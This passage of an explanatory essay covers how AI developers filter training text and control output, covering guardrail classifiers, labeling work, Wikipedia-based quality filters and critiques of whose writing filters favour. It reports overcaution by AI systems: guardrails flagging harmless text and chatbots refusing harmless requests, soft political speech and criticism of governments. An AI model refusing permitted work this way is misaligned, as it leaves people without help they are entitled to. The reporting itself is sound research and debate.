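Llama Guard and MD-Judge labeled an advertisement for cannabis sweets unsafe, while Qwen3Guard labeled it controversial. A third sentence claimed that the Democratic Party was using asylum as a cover for bringing in foreigners to enlarge its voter drive, and all three guardrails labeled it unsafe. Each guardrail's list has a category that could cover this claim, such as election falsehoods or misinformation, but one of the study's annotators wanted to keep the sentence because deleting it would remove a political point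 of view.

These results may not match how guardrails behave in a real chatbot. The researchers submitted single sentences from web pages as though a user had typed them, but developers build guardrails to classify conversations. The same audit found that guardrails flag sentences about some groups, such as transgender people, more often than sentences about other groups.

A guardrail can also flag text that its own list of categories doesn't cover. Chu and colleagues tested several guardrails on 665 prompts in the Mandarin used in Taiwan. In strict mode, Qwen3Guard flagged a request for a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine in the voice of Taiwan's president, even though its political category covers only deliberate falsehoods. Of its 21 false alarms, 18 involved politics. Qwen3Guard evidently learned a broader rule from its training examples than the written one.

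Llama Guard 3 made the opposite mistake and missed 58 of the 133 harmful prompts. It allowed a remark asking how many more years it would take for gay people to die out now that they can marry. Meta doesn't list Chinese among the model's supported languages, which probably explains some of the misses. Chu and colleagues were also promoting their own guardrail and had labelled the test prompts themselves.

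### Who labels the examples

Someone has to decide which examples are harmful before a guardrail can learn from them. In January 2023, *TIME* reported that OpenAI had paid Sama, an outsourcing company, to have workers in Kenya read and label passages about child sexual abuse, murder, torture and suicide. The workers took home roughly $1.32 to $2 an hour, and some described lasting distress. OpenAI wanted the labels for a classifier that could check ChatGPT's answers and remove harmful text from future training data, so controlling output and filtering training data both depend on such labeling. Sama ended the contract early, in February 2022. In July 2023, former workers petitioned Kenya's parliament to investigate their conditions.

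Since then, developers have used language models for much of the labelling. Several Qwen models voted on the labels for Qwen3Guard's training set of more than 1.19 million examples, and the team checked the results against a small set that people had labelled. Li, Dong and colleagues assigned a question to a category only if three models agreed. Four of the researchers then checked 458 questions and agreed with the assigned category 94.3% of the time.

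People still do some of the reading. Chu and colleagues used automatic scores to pick out 2,939 real prompts, and at least two annotators labelled each one. The researchers then had a model write three harmful variants of each of 882 harmless prompts. Annotators read all of those too and kept 633. OpenAI's 2026 document mentions "expert annotation" along with synthetic examples and anonymised user data, but does not state who the annotators are, where they live or what they earn.

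Automatic labelling spares workers from reading a lot of abuse. It also gives more influence to the few people who label the reference examples, because the models' votes are tuned to match those people's judgments and then used to label a million other examples.

### Refusing harmless requests

People often complain that output controls block reasonable requests. Meta warns that Llama Guard 3 may increase refusals of harmless prompts. In an internal test, its newer Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of harmful English answers and wrongly flagged 11% of harmless ones.

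Filters probably flag harmless text less often in everyday use than in tests, since test sets tend to include many borderline cases. The measured rate also depends heavily on the test. Meta's Llama Guard 3 card reports that the model wrongly flagged 4% of harmless English answers, but the Llama Guard 4 card implies a rate of about 14% for Llama Guard 3 on a different internal test.

Training on ratings can cause the same problem. The Qwen team tested its refusal-prone model on 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones, but doesn't specify which of them the 96.6% refusal rate covers. If it covers all 2,210, the model refused at least 135 of the harmless prompts, or 64%. If it covers only the harmful ones, it doesn't measure how often the model refuses harmless requests.

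Developers try to reduce these errors by training on harmless examples that resemble harmful ones. The Qwen team paired a question about making a bomb with one about making a cake, so that its guardrail wouldn't learn to react to the word "make". Meta collected harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. OpenAI used sentence templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled the blank with either a group of people or an object such as "black blanket". Adding 69,000 of these examples raised an earlier classifier's average precision on hate from 0.42 to 0.55.

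Supporters of output controls can also point out that users notice a wrongful refusal and can complain, and the developer can correct it within days. But users can't tell that a useful page was missing from a chatbot's training data.

### Suppressing a behaviour without erasing it

Li, Chen and colleagues accept the objection that post-training hides an ability without removing it, citing a finding by Lee and colleagues (2024) that post-training bypasses the mechanism behind toxic text. Unlike supporters of pretraining filters, they argue that if developers can't remove a model's knowledge of toxicity, they should make that knowledge clear enough for the model to be steered away from it.

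The objection to relying on output controls matters most for open-weight models, which run without guardrails or steering unless the people who download the models add them. This is a strong argument for filtering text about dangerous biology before training.

The argument is weaker for hate speech, since filtering toxic text did not reliably protect the models that O'Brien and colleagues tested. If neither approach gives lasting protection against someone determined to produce abuse, the case for filtering hateful text depends mainly on whether filtering makes a model less toxic in ordinary use.

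## The case for trusted sources such as Wikipedia

Filtering training data and controlling output both depend on someone's definition of harm, so some developers would rather start from text they already trust. People keep inventing new slurs and other ways to be hateful, which means the work of removing bad text never ends. Selecting good text requires only enough good examples, and it excludes whatever doesn't resemble them, including kinds of abuse that nobody thought to forbid.

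Developers looking for a trusted source usually choose Wikipedia first. Johnson, Kaffee and Redi (2024), in *Wikimedia data for AI*, describe its articles as generally long, well written and high in quality. Two of the three work for the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, but developers with no such connection have also treated it as a high-quality source. Wikipedia exists in over 300 languages, and the foundation regularly publishes copies of the articles that anyone can download.

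Wikipedia's licence is part of its appeal. Rights holders have brought numerous lawsuits over unlicensed training text, with possible damages in the billions of dollars, according to *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025). Wikipedia's licence lets anyone reuse its articles, even commercially, if they credit the source and share adapted versions on the same terms. It is less clear how a chatbot could give that credit, since researchers are still working out how to trace an answer to the training texts behind it.

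Wikipedia also has detailed articles on offensive subjects such as racial slurs, genocide and pornography. Most of them discuss a harm without committing it, a distinction that Mendu and colleagues tried to teach their classifier. A model trained on these articles can learn what a slur means and whom it targets. That partly answers the worry that a model trained without toxic text would know nothing about hate speech, although an encyclopedia contains few examples of the abuse people actually write.

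### Wikipedia's rules

Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles, without qualifications or prior approval. Editors hold one another to three core content policies.

*Neutral point of view* requires an article to represent all significant viewpoints in proportion to their prominence in reliable sources, so the article on the Earth doesn't present flat-Earth belief as a rival theory. Editors should also attribute opinions to the people who hold them instead of stating them as fact.

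*Verifiability* means that readers can check a statement against a published source. An editor who adds a claim that others dispute, or probably will, must cite a source for it, and anyone may delete the claim if it has none. This applies even to true claims, so a retired engineer who remembers building a bridge still needs to cite a publication that describes the work.

Wikipedia's *No original research* policy forbids editors from drawing conclusions that go beyond their sources, for instance by combining two reports to imply something neither states.

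All three policies depend on which sources count as reliable. Wikipedia's guideline favours independent publications with a reputation for checking facts, such as academic journals and established newspapers, and excludes most personal blogs and social media posts. Editors debate particular outlets on public discussion pages. Wikipedia therefore relies on outside publishers for much of the judgement about truth and balance, and an article can only be as neutral as the sources its editors accept.

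Volunteers mostly enforce Wikipedia's rules after an edit is public. They patrol recent changes, reverse vandalism, mark claims that lack a citation and debate whether to delete articles. Johnson and colleagues describe software that helps them, including one program that predicts, in 47 languages, whether other editors will reverse an edit and another that picks out sentences that need a citation. Norms vary between language editions, and errors and gaps remain in all of them. Still, volunteers have at least tried to check the articles against sources, which no toxicity classifier or quality filter does.

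### Training text, tests and looking things up

The simplest way to use Wikipedia is to train a model on it. *Towards Fully Bilingual Deep Language Modeling* (2020) reports that Google trained BERT on 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia and 800 million words of books. Wikipedia therefore made up about 76% of the text. Its share of training text fell sharply once developers turned to the wider web.

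| Model (year of paper) | Wikipedia text | Share of the training mix |
|---|---|---|
| BERT (2018) | 2.5 billion words | 76% |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 billion tokens | 3% |
| LLaMA (2023) | 83 gigabytes, in 20 languages | 4.5% |
| OLMo 2 (2025), pretraining | 3.7 billion tokens, with Wikibooks | about 0.1% |
| OLMo 2 (2025), mid-training | the same text, sometimes repeated | 3.6% to 7.1% |

OpenAI deliberately gave Wikipedia extra weight in GPT-3's training, raising it from 0.6% of the tokens collected to 3% of the training mix. It trained the model on Wikipedia 3.4 times over, but used less than half of the filtered Common Crawl text. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) explain that they accepted a little overfitting, in which a model learns repeated text too closely, in exchange for better training material. Meta did much the same with LLaMA, training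 it on Wikipedia about two and a half times over.

Wikipedia's share of training data has shrunk since BERT, GPT-3 and LLaMA, because training collections have grown to trillions of tokens and Wikipedia has not kept pace. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the smaller versions of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, were pretrained on about 4 trillion tokens. Wikipedia was about a thousandth of that, but the developers used it again in the more selective mid-training phase. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that Wikipedia and Wikibooks made up 7.1% of the smallest mid-training mix and that the largest mix repeated them four times. The pretraining share alone therefore understates how much weight developers give Wikipedia.

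Later open models still include Wikipedia. *K2-V2* (2025) lists 15 billion words of Wikipedia among its sources, along with 46 billion words of an extended version. Leading commercial developers disclose too little for outsiders to calculate Wikipedia's share of their training text. One pass through a Wikipedia collection the size of OLMo 2's would make up less than 0.04% of GPT-6 Astra's training text, though the share could be much higher if OpenAI repeats the text. None of these percentages include the copies of Wikipedia pages in Common Crawl.

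Researchers also use Wikipedia articles to build tests such as SQuAD, a well-known set of questions and answers. But a model trained on Wikipedia may have memorised the answers. Brown and colleagues dropped four Wikipedia-based tests of text prediction because GPT-3's training data contained all of the material. A newer test, FreshWiki, avoids this problem by using highly rated articles that editors wrote mostly after a chosen date. The model has to write the article with citations, and the test measures how faithful the text is to the sources cited. This comes closer to testing Wikipedia's own standard of verifiability than a quiz does.

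Finally, a chatbot can look things up in Wikipedia while it answers. Software searches a collection for relevant passages and puts them in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to rely on what it learned in training. An early system, RAG, searched 21 million Wikipedia passages. It scored 44.5% on Natural Questions, a test that relies heavily on detailed facts from Wikipedia, while GPT-3 scored 29.9% without looking anything up. The comparison favours RAG somewhat, because its developers had also trained it on questions from the test's training set. GPT-3 did slightly better on trivia questions, scoring 71.2% against RAG's 68%.

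Chatbots with web search now do the same with live pages. An editor's correction can reach the chatbot the next time it searches, while an error in the training text stays until the developer retrains the model.

### GPT-3's classifier

Wikipedia's three billion tokens were only 1% of the 300 billion OpenAI trained GPT-3 on. A developer who trusts Wikipedia therefore needs more text like it, and can find that text by using Wikipedia as a reference corpus.

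OpenAI's classifier used logistic regression. It counted how often each word appeared on a page, ignoring word order, then multiplied each count by a learned weight and turned the total into a score between 0 and 1. Its examples of bad text were unfiltered pages from Common Crawl, some of which must have been good.

The random number in OpenAI's rule came from a Pareto distribution, in which most draws are close to 0 and a few are large. A page with score *s* survived if the draw was greater than 1 − *s*. The chance that a draw exceeds some value *x* is (1 + *x*)^−*α*, and the team set the exponent *α* to 9. Putting 1 − *s* in place of *x* gives the chance of keeping a page:

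P(keep) = (2 − *s*)^−9

| Score | Calculation | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.9^−9 | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 1.5^−9 | 2.6% |
| 0.9 | 1.1^−9 | 42% |
| 1.0 | 1^−9 | 100% |

The formula works with the Pareto distribution in NumPy, the programming library the team used, where draws start at 0. In the textbook version, draws start at 1, so every page with a score above 0 would pass.

A page that scores 0.9 is about 137 times as likely to survive as one that scores 0.1, but low-scoring pages can still make up much of what survives if there are enough of them. Suppose a collection has 900,000 pages that score 0.1 and 10,000 that score 0.9. The rule would keep about 2,800 of the low-scoring pages and 4,200 of the high-scoring ones, so 40% of the surviving pages would look very little like the reference corpus.

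The exponent controls how strict the filter is. OpenAI chose 9 to match the scores that its classifier gave to the Reddit-linked pages in the reference corpus. The builders of the Pile used the same rule with their own classifier, and *The Pile* (2021) reports that an exponent of 9 would have kept 6% of their Common Crawl pages, while an exponent of 3 kept 24%. They chose 3 because it left them with the amount of text they needed, so the line they drew between good and bad text depended partly on how much text they wanted.

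### Perplexity and citations

CCNet, a set of tools that Facebook researchers built for cleaning Common Crawl, compares pages with Wikipedia in a different way. Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019) trained a small language model on Wikipedia in each of 48 languages to predict each token from the four before it. They then measured how well each model predicted every web page in its language.

Their measure was perplexity. If a model gives the *n* tokens of a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the text's perplexity is (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*). For example, if three tokens have probabilities of 1/10, 1/20 and 1/40, the product is 1/8,000 and the perplexity is 20, the same as if each token had been one of 20 equally likely options. Low perplexity means the text reads like Wikipedia.

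Wenzek and colleagues divided the pages in each language into three equal groups by perplexity. Journalism and other well-written text landed in the best third, and lists of keywords got poor scores. But some valid text, including chatty blog comments and specialist forums full of jargon, fell into the worst third because its vocabulary was so unlike Wikipedia's. The researchers decided not to delete anything based on the score, though later developers who used their tools were less cautious.

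The cut-offs differ between languages because the Wikipedias differ in size. The English model was trained on over forty times as much text as the Gujarati one, so their perplexities aren't comparable. Dividing each language's pages into thirds avoids that problem, but it puts a third of the pages in the top group however good or bad the web is in that language.

Two of the team's experiments tested Wikipedia as a standard of quality and as training text. In the first, the researchers ranked English web pages by their similarity to Wikipedia, used each third to learn numerical representations of words, and tested these on analogies. The most similar third scored 77.9, the middle third 74.2 and the least similar 62.0, so similarity to Wikipedia did track something useful. In the second, they trained BERT models either on Wikipedia or on the most similar third of the web pages. The web-trained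 models did better on a reasoning test in all four languages tried, by 3.3 points on average, so text that resembled Wikipedia was better training material than Wikipedia itself. The gap was 2.2 points in English, where the two amounts of text were roughly equal, and 7 points in Urdu, mainly because Urdu Wikipedia is so small.

In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues at Meta (2023) combined CCNet's tools with a classifier trained to tell pages that Wikipedia cites from pages picked at random. They discarded every page that didn't look like one Wikipedia would cite. Unlike OpenAI's rule, this one kept no low-scoring pages. It also used a different standard of quality, since a page that Wikipedia cites might be a newspaper report or a table of government statistics and needn't read like an encyclopedia.

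In effect, Meta tried to extend Wikipedia's rule on reliable sources to the whole web. Wikipedia's editors can consider both a text and who published it, but the classifier used only the text, so an invented story in the style of a newspaper report could pass.

Other developers borrowed these methods. According to *AboutMe* (2024), the filter for Google's PaLM also used Wikipedia as an example of good text, and the RedPajama collection copied the citation test.

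These filters assume that trusted text contains little hatred or obscenity and that similar text will be clean too, so they don't check for either directly. Longpre and colleagues found that documents with high toxicity scores tend to get higher quality scores, which counts against this assumption. Selecting good text is simpler than finding all the bad text when a developer uses Wikipedia's own articles, but it is much less dependable when the developer uses a classifier to find similar pages.

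### Newer standards of good text

Opinion on quality classifiers has shifted quickly. *Dolma* (2024) describes how the Allen Institute for AI avoided them and relied on simple rules, such as removing paragraphs that don't end in punctuation. Less than a year later, the institute took the web pages for OLMo 2 from a collection that kept only the 10% a quality classifier scored highest.

That collection came from *DataComp-LM* (DCLM, 2024), which compared ways of choosing training text by training otherwise identical models on the text each one selected. DCLM trained several fastText classifiers that differed only in their reference corpus, kept the 10% of pages that each classifier scored highest, and trained 7-billion-parameter models on those pages. The core score below averages 22 tests, with 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect answers. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gets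 about 25%.

| Reference corpus | Core score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions with answers, plus Reddit explanations | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| Wikipedia, Reddit-linked pages and books (as for GPT-3) | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Wikipedia alone | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| Reddit-linked pages alone | 34.7 | 25.0 |

The examples that worked best came from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, and from popular posts on a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) notes that both are far from encyclopedia prose. Wikipedia alone did no better than having no quality classifier. A model of the same size trained on RefinedWeb, which is filtered only by rules and deduplication, scored 36.9. The comparison is loose because the team applied its classifiers to its own reconstruction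 of RefinedWeb.

Wikipedia was still somewhat useful as one reference among several. In a test with smaller models, a perplexity filter based on Wikipedia, books and academic papers raised the core score from 27.5 to 29.0, and the new classifier raised it to 30.2.

The DCLM team also tried adding trusted sources, replacing a third of the web text with Wikipedia, books, academic papers, computer code and answers from Stack Exchange. This raised the score of a model trained on C4 from 23.7 to 25.9, but lowered the score of a model trained on the team's own filtered pages from 31.1 to 29.9. The experiment didn't test Wikipedia separately, so Wikipedia may have helped while one of the other sources did harm. All of these scores measure knowledge and reasoning, so they don't show which reference corpus produces the least offensive model.

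FineWeb-Edu selects web pages for their educational value. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes how its builders had Llama 3 score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5. A page earned its first point for containing some basic information relevant to education, its third for being coherent and suited to a school curriculum, and its fifth for being outstanding and easy to follow. The team focused the prompt on primary and middle school so that Llama 3 wouldn't favour highly technical pages. They then trained a small classifier on these scores and used it to keep pages rated 3 or higher, which left 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. A model trained on those tokens scored 57% on school science questions, compared with 46% for one trained on ordinary FineWeb.

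Educational text overlaps only partly with Wikipedia. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu predicted Wikipedia's mathematics articles better than the ordinary FineWeb model did, with a perplexity of 9.9 against 12.7. It was worse at predicting arts and entertainment articles, with a perplexity of 19.0 against 13.7.

The educational filter also raised the model's perplexity by 14% to 32% on nine sources from the "manosphere", a group of online communities known for misogyny. A model that predicts such writing badly is presumably less likely to produce it. But perplexity rose by 25% on an ordinary sample of Reddit, so the filter seems to have removed informal writing in general, with no special effect on misogyny.

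Classifiers with different standards choose very different pages. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) compared the 1,000 web domains that contributed most under each of the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers, and only 368 were on both lists. In tests for *SmolLM2* (2025), FineWeb-Edu produced better results on school and exam subjects, and DCLM on everyday common sense, so the team used both in a ratio of 60 to 40. *Olmo 3* (2025) sorted web pages by 24 topics and 20 levels of quality, then weighted the 480 resulting groups separately instead of applying a single cut-off.

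Kandpal and colleagues built the Common Pile from 30 sources of public domain or openly licensed text, including the English-language wikis that the Wikimedia Foundation runs. They used DCLM's classifier only on web pages, with a very low threshold to remove garbled text, and ran separate toxicity classifiers. Their 7-billion-parameter model beat others of similar size and training budget on more than half of the tests. It did worse on tests of everyday situations, possibly because openly licensed text includes few personal blogs or pages about hobbies and sport. Using only selected sources can therefore weaken a model in some areas, even if every source is good.

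### Where Wikipedia still sets the standard

Wikipedia has largely lost its place as the explicit model of good writing for English web pages, at least among the open collections that outsiders can examine. It has kept more of that role in other languages, where good examples are scarce. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) added two sets of Wikipedia-based questions and instructions to the examples for their multilingual filter. The filter selected better training text than single-language filters did in Chinese and Spanish, but accuracy rose by only about half a point in Chinese and one point in Spanish.

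In another of their experiments, a classifier trained only on Nordic languages chose French pages that produced a slightly better model than the pages a French classifier chose. This could mean high-quality text looks similar in every language, but the researchers admit it could also mean the classifiers recognise formatting that their good examples share across languages.

Wikipedia's style also gives text an advantage with filters that never used Wikipedia as a reference corpus. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) told a language model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and about 6% or 7% of the pages (the paper gives both figures) went from rejected to accepted. Two similar classifiers from Nvidia also gave the rewritten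 pages higher scores. Some of the increase may be deserved, because a rewritten page is often clearer and the scoring instructions reward coherence.

The labels that FineWeb-Edu's classifier learned from seem to be part of the problem. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked students to score 100 pages using the same instructions as a Llama 3.1 model, and the students' scores averaged 0.77 points lower. The gap may be smaller on typical pages, because these were pages where rewriting had made the most difference. One possible explanation is that the selection was circular. Meta chose web pages for the first LLaMA by their similarity to pages cited in Wikipedia, and a later Llama model's scores then determined which pages were educational enough for FineWeb-Edu.

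## The case that filters impose one group's norms

A filter that selects for text resembling Wikipedia favours people who already write that way. Scholars of language and discrimination argue that such filters benefit groups that already have more power. Conservative and free-speech critics argue that the people who choose the sources and write the rules lean left and treat disagreement as harm. Both groups assume that no filter is neutral, because someone has to decide which text is good or harmful.

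### A skewed web, filtered again

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, argue that web text is skewed even before anyone filters it, with young people and people in rich countries overrepresented. Surveys found that only 8.8% to 15% of Wikipedia's editors were women or girls. People who feel unwelcome on the big platforms may write elsewhere, such as in a community of older bloggers who write about age discrimination, but collections like Common Crawl are less likely to include sites with few links.

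Filtering narrows the sample further. C4's blocklist consists mostly of words about sex, with a few racial slurs and white supremacist terms. It includes "twink", a slang word for a young gay man, so it removes pages on which gay men talk among themselves. It also removes text in which people reclaim a slur used against them. GPT-3's classifier reportedly removed unintelligible pages, but Bender and colleagues point out that nobody had measured what else it removed.

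"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" objects both to training on the unfiltered web, where it says white supremacist and misogynistic views are more common than in the general population, and to collecting everything and then trying to remove the bad parts. It recommends that developers choose what to include, seek out communities that write little online, and collect only as much text as they can afford to document. A developer who followed that last recommendation would struggle to justify a collection of 10 trillion tokens.

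Bender and colleagues also warn of "value-lock", in which a model keeps an older way of describing events until someone retrains it. For example, as the Black Lives Matter movement grew, Wikipedia's editors covered shootings of Black people faster and more fully, and returned to articles about older cases. A model trained before then would not reflect those changes. A list of forbidden words can go out of date in the same way.

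### Epistemic injustice

Some critics describe the harm in terms borrowed from the philosopher Miranda Fricker. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), she uses the title phrase to mean wronging someone "specifically in their capacity as a knower", and distinguishes two forms.

Testimonial injustice occurs when prejudice leads a listener to give a speaker too little credibility. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) gives the example of Flint, Michigan, where officials repeatedly dismissed residents' complaints about foul-smelling tap water until researchers found alarming levels of lead in it. Hermeneutical injustice occurs when a society lacks the concepts people need to make their experience understood. The paper's example is transgender people in places where few others know that gender can vary. It also reports the criticism that Fricker gave too little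 credit to Black feminist scholars who had explored similar ideas before her.

Fricker's theory needs some adjustment to fit filters, since a word list isn't a listener and has no prejudices. But Fricker allows for power that works through norms and inequalities as well as through individuals. A filter can have much the same effect as a prejudiced listener if it removes text because of how the writer's group writes. If it removes most of what a group has written about itself, the model may also lack the concepts to explain that group's experience to others.

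Stranisci and colleagues apply the theory to both filters and guardrails, which they say cause "epistemic erasure". They want developers to publish how often each word list flags text about different groups and to consult members of those groups about how the training data represents them.

### GPT-3's filter and American school newspapers

These arguments need evidence that filters favour some people's writing. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) looked for it by rebuilding GPT-3's quality filter from the description in OpenAI's paper. They wanted to expose the filter's language ideology. Linguists use this term for the shared, often unspoken beliefs that justify how a society uses language, such as the belief that formal English is the correct kind.

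They trained their version on 240 million words from the same kinds of sources as OpenAI's reference corpus and 240 million words of raw Common Crawl. The classifier told the two apart about 92% of the time on text it hadn't seen.

The researchers then needed one kind of writing from many places, and chose high school newspapers. Many American schools publish theirs with the same website template, which made the articles easy to collect. The final set had 910,000 articles from 1,410 schools, published between 2010 and 2019. They used each school's address to look up local home values, education levels and voting.

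Subject and style had large effects on the scores. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. Words such as "I" and "you" lowered a score by 5 points, while doubling an article's length raised it by 9. A chatty interview with a graduating student scored 0.001, and a report on the football player Colin Kaepernick's Nike campaign scored 0.99.

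The researchers next compared 968 schools, using a statistical model that estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. They also ran two versions that each added a factor, one the students' race and the other the county's Republican vote in 2016. The table gives the change in a school's average score in percentage points. Figures in brackets could easily be due to chance.

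| Difference between schools | Main version | With race | With Republican vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely rural county instead of entirely urban | −6.9 | −7.3 | (−2.1) |
| All local adults have degrees instead of none | +5.9 | +4.9 | +6.7 |
| Home values twice as high | +1.0 | (+0.7) | (+0.3) |
| Twice as many students | +0.6 | +0.5 | +0.6 |
| All votes Republican instead of none | | | −11.4 |
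| Share of variation explained | 14% | 15% | 16% |

Each effect is small, but they add up. The main version predicts an average score of about 0.36 for a public school with 2,000 students in an entirely urban county where 60% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000. It predicts about 0.24 for an otherwise similar school with 500 students in a county that is 80% rural, where 20% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $100,000. Under OpenAI's rule, an article with the higher score would have a 1.2% chance of being kept, about twice the chance of an article with the lower score.

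The link with wealth is less secure than the paper's summary suggests, because it weakens in both alternative versions. The links with education and school size persist in all three. Each version explains less than a fifth of the variation between schools.

Gururangan and colleagues also checked whether high scores matched other measures of quality. They scored 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable and 7,700 from ones they rate as unreliable, and found no significant difference in scores. An article claiming that Germany was starving unvaccinated people to death scored 0.93.

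They then scored 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. The examiners' marks correlated only weakly with the filter's scores (0.12, where 1 would be perfect). The filter's scores depended far more on the essay question, averaging 0.74 for essays about whether advertisements exaggerate and 0.05 for essays about travelling with a tour guide. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays tended to score lower than prize-winning fiction and non-fiction, and lower even than a collection of fan fiction.

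OpenAI designed the filter to find text resembling its reference corpus, so its failure to spot false news or good poetry wasn't a malfunction. But these results make it hard to justify discarding a rural student's article by claiming that the text kept instead was truer or better written.

### Ten filters and ten million websites

School newspapers are a narrow sample, and GPT-3's filter was only one of many. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues tested ten filters, six for quality and four for detecting English, on a much larger part of the web. They found 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, where owners describe themselves, and used software to extract each owner's interests, occupation and country. They then ran another page from each site through the filters.

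For the filters that score pages, the researchers checked whose pages would remain if a developer kept only roughly the top tenth, and whose would be removed if a developer dropped roughly the bottom tenth. The results depended on the reference corpus.

| Reference corpus | Kept most often | Removed most often |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit-linked pages | Game developers (43%), data scientists (35%) | Home inspectors (31%), realtors (26%) |
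| Wikipedia | Sopranos (33%), conductors (32%) | Wedding planners (21%), home inspectors (20%) |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | News correspondents (32%), mayors (30%) | Quilters (25%), home inspectors (24%) |

These classifiers appear to sort pages largely by subject, so they disadvantage people who write about certain subjects. A home inspector's page probably scores badly because Wikipedia and the pages popular on Reddit contain little about inspecting houses. A model trained on the surviving pages may answer questions about opera better than questions about damp cellars.

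The filters didn't always favour the powerful. The researchers expected organisations to score higher than individuals because organisations can pay for editing, but all the filters tended to favour individuals. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations did score lower, though the relationship was small. A country's wealth had no significant relationship with its scores. The study didn't cover race or gender, which people seldom state on these pages.

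Regional differences were clearest in the tools that detect English, which do not measure quality. One such tool, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page linked to Eastern Asia as one linked to Northern Europe. Some of the affected pages mixed English with another language, and on others the tools misclassified product or place names as foreign text. Pages from Asia still scored lowest after the researchers controlled for subject and length.

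Lucy and colleagues add that removal doesn't always harm the writer, because some people would rather not have companies train models on their work.

### Conservative and free-speech critics

Conservatives also doubt that AI companies and their advisers are neutral. National Review (2023), an American conservative magazine, complained that ChatGPT would write a story in which Hillary Clinton won the presidency but refused to write right-wing equivalents on the grounds that they were misinformation.

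National Review's deeper objection is that developers can end a debate by labeling an opinion harmful, without showing that it is wrong. Its main example was ChatGPT's statement that transgender women are women. In a May 2022 Pew poll, 60% of Americans said that sex assigned at birth determines whether a person is a man or a woman, up from 54% in 2017. On this view, a few companies are overruling a growing majority in the name of preventing harm. The magazine accepted that AI systems can't be neutral about values, and asked for an open, democratic discussion of which values to build in.

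That complaint concerns ChatGPT's answers, but other conservatives object to how models are made. The Blaze's *Trump and Elon want truth online* blames the training data more than the developers, since so much of it dates from what the outlet calls the internet's "woke tyranny" era. It proposes that people write and curate a new set of true facts for models to use, though someone would still have to choose the curators. The Daily Signal objects to the outside groups that advise developers, pointing out that Anthropic names the Global Project Against Hate and Extremism as a partner in its work on extremist content.

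Gururangan and colleagues' appendix contains some of the best evidence for a political slant in filtering. When they included voting in their analysis, school newspapers in a county with a Republican vote 50 points higher scored about 6 points lower, and being rural no longer mattered. They left voting out of their main results because they found wealth and geography more plausible than parents' politics as explanations of how students write. Rural areas and Republican voting overlap so much that the data can't separate their effects. They also note that 43% of Reddit's users in 2016 were liberal and 19% conservative, and Reddit's links helped to define good text for GPT-3.

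But a filter that gives a score of 0.93 to a conspiracy story about vaccines is evidently not checking for liberal opinions. Harm filters may even lean conservative, since Gururangan and colleagues cite research in which Perspective's scores matched the attitudes of conservative white annotators.

Free-speech advocates object to the restrictions regardless of which side benefits. In 2024, Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt, of the project The Future of Free Speech, asked chatbots for "soft" hate speech, meaning controversial statements that may hurt people but aren't recognised as incitement under international human rights law. Their prompts included requests for arguments that transgender women shouldn't play in women's tournaments and that white Protestants hold too much power in the United States. According to an extract in Reason, most of the chatbots refused over 40% of the prompts and often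 argued only one side of a question, though the evidence of one-sidedness was anecdotal. The Future of Free Speech's *That Violates My Policies* (2025) reports that some models had become more open by April 2025.

Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt would rather have chatbots add context or opposing facts than refuse, and would let users adjust the settings. They would keep outright refusal for cases such as child sexual abuse material. They warn that refusing too much may push people towards chatbots that specialise in hate.

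Models may also pick up the norms of governments. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten commercial models to write flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. The models refused 14% of requests about countries that permit such criticism and 34% of requests about countries that restrict it, even though the Board sent the requests from Australia. Gemini 3 Pro declined to criticise the King of Thailand, citing the country's laws against insulting the monarchy.

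The Board couldn't tell whether the gap came from training data, post-training or deliberate restrictions, and it warns that a model's stated reasons are unreliable. It wants companies to check for effects on human rights at every stage, beginning with the choice of training data.

Scholars of discrimination and conservative critics would often want opposite changes to a filter. National Review considers a rule suspect if most people disagree with it. Bender and colleagues think majority views already have too much influence. They would want more writing by transgender people in the training data, while a conservative might see that addition as more slant.

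The two camps sometimes want to keep the same text. Stranisci and colleagues' annotators read 500 sentences and wanted to keep 54, including the claim about Democrats and asylum, because the sentences expressed a political viewpoint. They marked 17 for removal as politically slanted.

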